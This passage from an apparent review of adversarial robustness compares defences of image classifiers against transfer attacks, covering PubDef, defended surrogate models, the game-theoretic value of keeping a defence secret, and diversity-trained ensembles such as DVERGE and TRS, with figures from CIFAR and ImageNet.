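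Ensemble adversarial training, like PubDef, used fixed, pre-trained networks. It withstood the transfer attacks of its day, but the translation-invariant ensemble attack later fooled its classifiers about 80% of the time. PubDef could also fail against newer attacks. It uses a better set of source models, trains against a multi-step attack and has withstood a much harder test, but that test covers only the attacks of 2023.

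DRA would be an obvious attack to try next. The threat model rules it out because it fine-tunes its surrogate, but anyone could publish a fine-tuned network for others to download. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate. They also considered only attacks that limit how much each pixel value can change.

An attacker with full access to PubDef's weights can use PGD to reduce its accuracy to zero, so it is unsuitable for software that runs on users' own devices. The Square attack, which needs only query access, cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding slight random noise to each input raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. An adversarially trained network with the same noise reached 78.9% under attack and 85.0% on clean images, so most of PubDef's advantage was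 gone.

### Should a defender keep the defence secret?

Most tests of transfer attacks use undefended surrogates, as the 2019 experiment did. Fenaux and colleagues studied attackers who use defended ones. They ran nine attacks on 18 surrogates and tested the resulting images on 163 other models, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the victims' clean error, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate in the table is the one with median robustness.

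| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended victims | CIFAR-10, defended victims | ImageNet, undefended victims | ImageNet, defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks did better when the surrogate matched the victim. For VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also averages gradients from nearby images, switching to the defended surrogate raised the damage to defended CIFAR-10 models from 3.4 to 17.2 points. This fits the idea that defended networks respond to similar features, which differ from many that ordinary networks use. The benchmark's results for the adversarially trained model therefore probably understate what a well-prepared attacker could do.

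The surrogate's robustness seemed to have little effect on attack success. Across ten defended surrogates, the two had a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. With only ten models, though, a correlation of 0.5 could be chance or a real effect.

If matching helps the attacker, a defender might gain by hiding whether the classifier has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how large that gain would be. The table shows the victim's percentage error rate under VNI-FGSM on ImageNet.

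| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

Suppose the defender announces the choice. The better option is then the defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. Suppose instead that both sides choose without seeing the other's move. The defender's best strategy is to use the undefended model with probability q, chosen so that the attacker does equally well with either surrogate:

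$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q).$$

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.1%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by about 0.3 points. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, the reduction was never more than 1.04 points, and in seven of the 18 cases it was zero. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, which is true in their model, but the harm is very small.

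Even this small loss arises because the defender has to commit to one model. In a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender could publish the probability q without losing anything, as long as nobody learns which model will classify a given image.

Secrecy helps more against attackers who guess badly. If they assume that the victim is undefended, a defended ImageNet model's error rate is 30.0% instead of 36.4%, and the gap for the same attack on CIFAR-10 is nearly 14 points. A defender should not count on this, because an attacker can assume that there is a defence. In the ImageNet example, the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate 95% of the time. PubDef depends on stronger secrecy, since the defender has to hide the weights themselves.

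The same figures give a rough idea of when a defence is worth having at all. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the defended models were wrong 28.3% of the time and the undefended ones 24.2%. If an attacker who knows the choice alters a share a of the incoming images with VNI-FGSM, the defended model makes fewer errors overall when

$$28.34(1-a)+36.41a<24.22(1-a)+58.16a,$$

which means when a is above about 16%. Few systems face that many attacks. A defence can still be worthwhile below that share, but only if an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary one. The two groups contain different architectures, so the 16% is only a rough guide.

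Defenders can also choose at random among several defences. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied an attacker who fully knows every defence but not which one will handle the image. On CIFAR-10, images made to defeat one defence fooled another only 21.6% of the time on average. This is consistent with Fenaux and colleagues, since even matched surrogates added only modest damage. But the 21.6% figure comes from attacks on one defence at a time, so Rathbun and colleagues also designed MAGE, an attack that combines the gradients of several defences. They report that the best random mixture still improved robustness by 37.3% over the single defences they tested.

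### Ensembles trained to differ

An ensemble defence runs several networks and combines their outputs. Networks trained separately in the ordinary way tend to fail on the same adversarial images, so some defences train the members to fail on different ones. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) encourages the members to spread probability differently across the wrong labels while still predicting the right one. DVERGE trains each member to resist perturbations that exploit the other members' features. TRS makes the members' gradients less alike and their losses smoother.

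ADP trains ensemble members to rank the wrong labels differently on ordinary pictures, but they can still share the features that an attack exploits. DVERGE and TRS target these shared weaknesses more directly.

Sitawarin and colleagues included DVERGE and TRS in their comparison, each with adversarial training added. On CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack and TRS kept 66.7%, while a single adversarially trained network kept 68.8%. DVERGE and TRS were slightly more accurate than the single network on clean images, at 87.6% and 86.9% against 85.3%. On CIFAR-100, TRS did better than the single network under attack, with 39.1% against 32.8%, but was less accurate on clean images. DVERGE reached only 6.3% on clean CIFAR-100 images. It was designed for CIFAR-10, and Sitawarin and colleagues found it hard to train on other datasets.

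The ensembles also required too much compute for the researchers to train on ImageNet, since each combines several networks with adversarial training. These comparisons therefore give little evidence of how well diverse ensembles would do on the photographs used to test translation-invariant attacks.

A more basic reason to expect only modest gains from diversity training is that it targets only the weaknesses members share with each other. Averaging the members' outputs cancels weaknesses that belong to one member but keeps those they all share, which a transfer attack is most likely to find. Even after diversity training reduces these shared weaknesses, each member may still have weaknesses in common with some public network, and an attacker who uses several surrogates can exploit a different one in each member. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found on handwritten digits that a more varied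 pool takes more separate attacks to defeat, but their attacker knew every model in it. To resist an outsider, the members need to differ from the attacker's surrogates, and PubDef trains a single network directly for this.
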